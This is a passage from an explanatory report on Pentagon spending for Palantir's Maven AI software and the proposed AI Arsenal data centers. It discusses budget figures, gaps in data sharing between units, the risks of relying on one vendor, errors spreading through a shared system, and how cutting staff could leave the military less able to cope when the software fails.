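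Public budget figures do not show how much the Pentagon spends on targeting and how much on planning. The main budget line for Maven and related software was about $103 million in 2025 and $240 million in 2026. For 2027 the Pentagon requested more than $2 billion, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027 to move beyond ‘fragmented’* (2026). The Pentagon plans to ask for more than $1.9 billion in each of the following four years.

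| Item | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Maven and related software, 2027 request | More than $2 billion | Operations, planning and intelligence together |
| Wider access to Maven, part of the same request | More than $1.5 billion | Use of the whole system |
| AI Arsenal, 2027 request | $29.5 billion | Secure data centers and computer chips |
| Earlier five-year Army contract for Maven | About $100 million | Battlefield awareness, force management, supply and other uses |

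The last row, from GovCon Wire, shows that the problem is not new. Palantir sold one product for several purposes, so even the full contract price would not show what the Army spent on each. A Pentagon spokesperson declined to give DefenseScoop more detail on the 2027 request.

The largest item, AI Arsenal, is even harder to divide because the same chips could analyze drone video in the morning and simulate a campaign overnight. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Budget Estimates* (2026) explains that AI Arsenal would replace scattered groups of chips with a planned set of data centers. Congress may not fund it. AI Arsenal depends on a separate $350 billion package, which none of the congressional spending bills included, according to Washington Technology's *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 spending plans* (2026). In September, Mazol said the Pentagon was still seeking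 the money.

The figures show that the Pentagon wants to spend about 20 times as much on this line as it did two years earlier, mostly on a system that developed around targeting. If it separately recorded the hours people spend in Maven's targeting and planning tools, it could at least report how they use the software.

### Spreadsheets, slides and missing data

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think the hardest part of their proposals is getting the data. The Pentagon has made good progress in sharing intelligence and the locations of its own forces, but much less in sharing ordinary information, such as which trucks have drivers and which depots have the right shells. Small units often keep this information in their own spreadsheets, slides and notebooks, and at nearly every command the two researchers visited, someone joked that Microsoft Office was the military's main weapon.

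In their example, a target requires four long-range cruise missiles. The software finds two F-35s that can carry two missiles each, and two available pilots. If only the squadron's own files show whether those pilots are qualified to use that missile, a plan that took seconds to write has to wait while someone calls to ask, or go ahead on a guess that they are qualified.

Units have some good reasons to hold back their data. Outsiders may misread it, and the people who keep it know which entries are unreliable. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco would involve those people in deciding how the software should use it. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered every part of the Pentagon to list its data and how to access it. The order has strong backing, but a major Pentagon review called for better data sharing 20 years earlier, and the problem has persisted despite several sets of instructions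 since.

Better data would help with supply and scheduling almost immediately, because most of the unknowns there concern American forces, such as which pilots are qualified. It would do less for forecasts of a war's third month, which also depend on enemy decisions, such as whether Iran keeps attacking ships.

### Relying on one system

Putting targets, supplies and air missions in one system would make them easier to connect, but it would also make a failure more damaging. *Pentagon Expands Use of Palantir AI in New Defense Contract* (2026) reports critics' concerns that depending on one company for so much data could create security and oversight problems and make it hard to switch suppliers. Samuelson supported part of this concern when he praised Maven by saying there was "not much else" on the market that could do the same job. The lack of alternatives is a good reason to buy Maven,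 but it also weakens the buyer's position in negotiating the next contract.

The Pentagon has already had trouble relying on a single supplier of language models. Maven's language tools ran on Anthropic's Claude when the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out in early 2026. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not easily start using other models, because connecting them to classified networks takes a lot of work. He promised this would never happen again. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to provide models for those networks. This makes it easier to replace a model, but the Pentagon would still depend on Palantir for the system that runs it.

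A shared system can also spread mistakes. If someone enters the wrong number of shells for a depot, the error could affect the ammunition order, the choice of targets and the following week's plan. With separate spreadsheets, staff might notice that two figures disagreed. An enemy could also cause such errors on purpose, and Reed has warned that manipulated algorithms could lead logistics staff into "catastrophic decisions". A database of every depot, pilot and tanker would also be valuable to spies.

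Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that cutting staff could leave a military less able to cope when the software fails. If 20 people really do work that once took 2,000, they could do only about 1 percent of it without the software. Commanders could keep more people trained in the old methods, but that would reduce the savings. They could also switch Maven off without warning partway through an exercise and record how many missions the staff still plan the next day.
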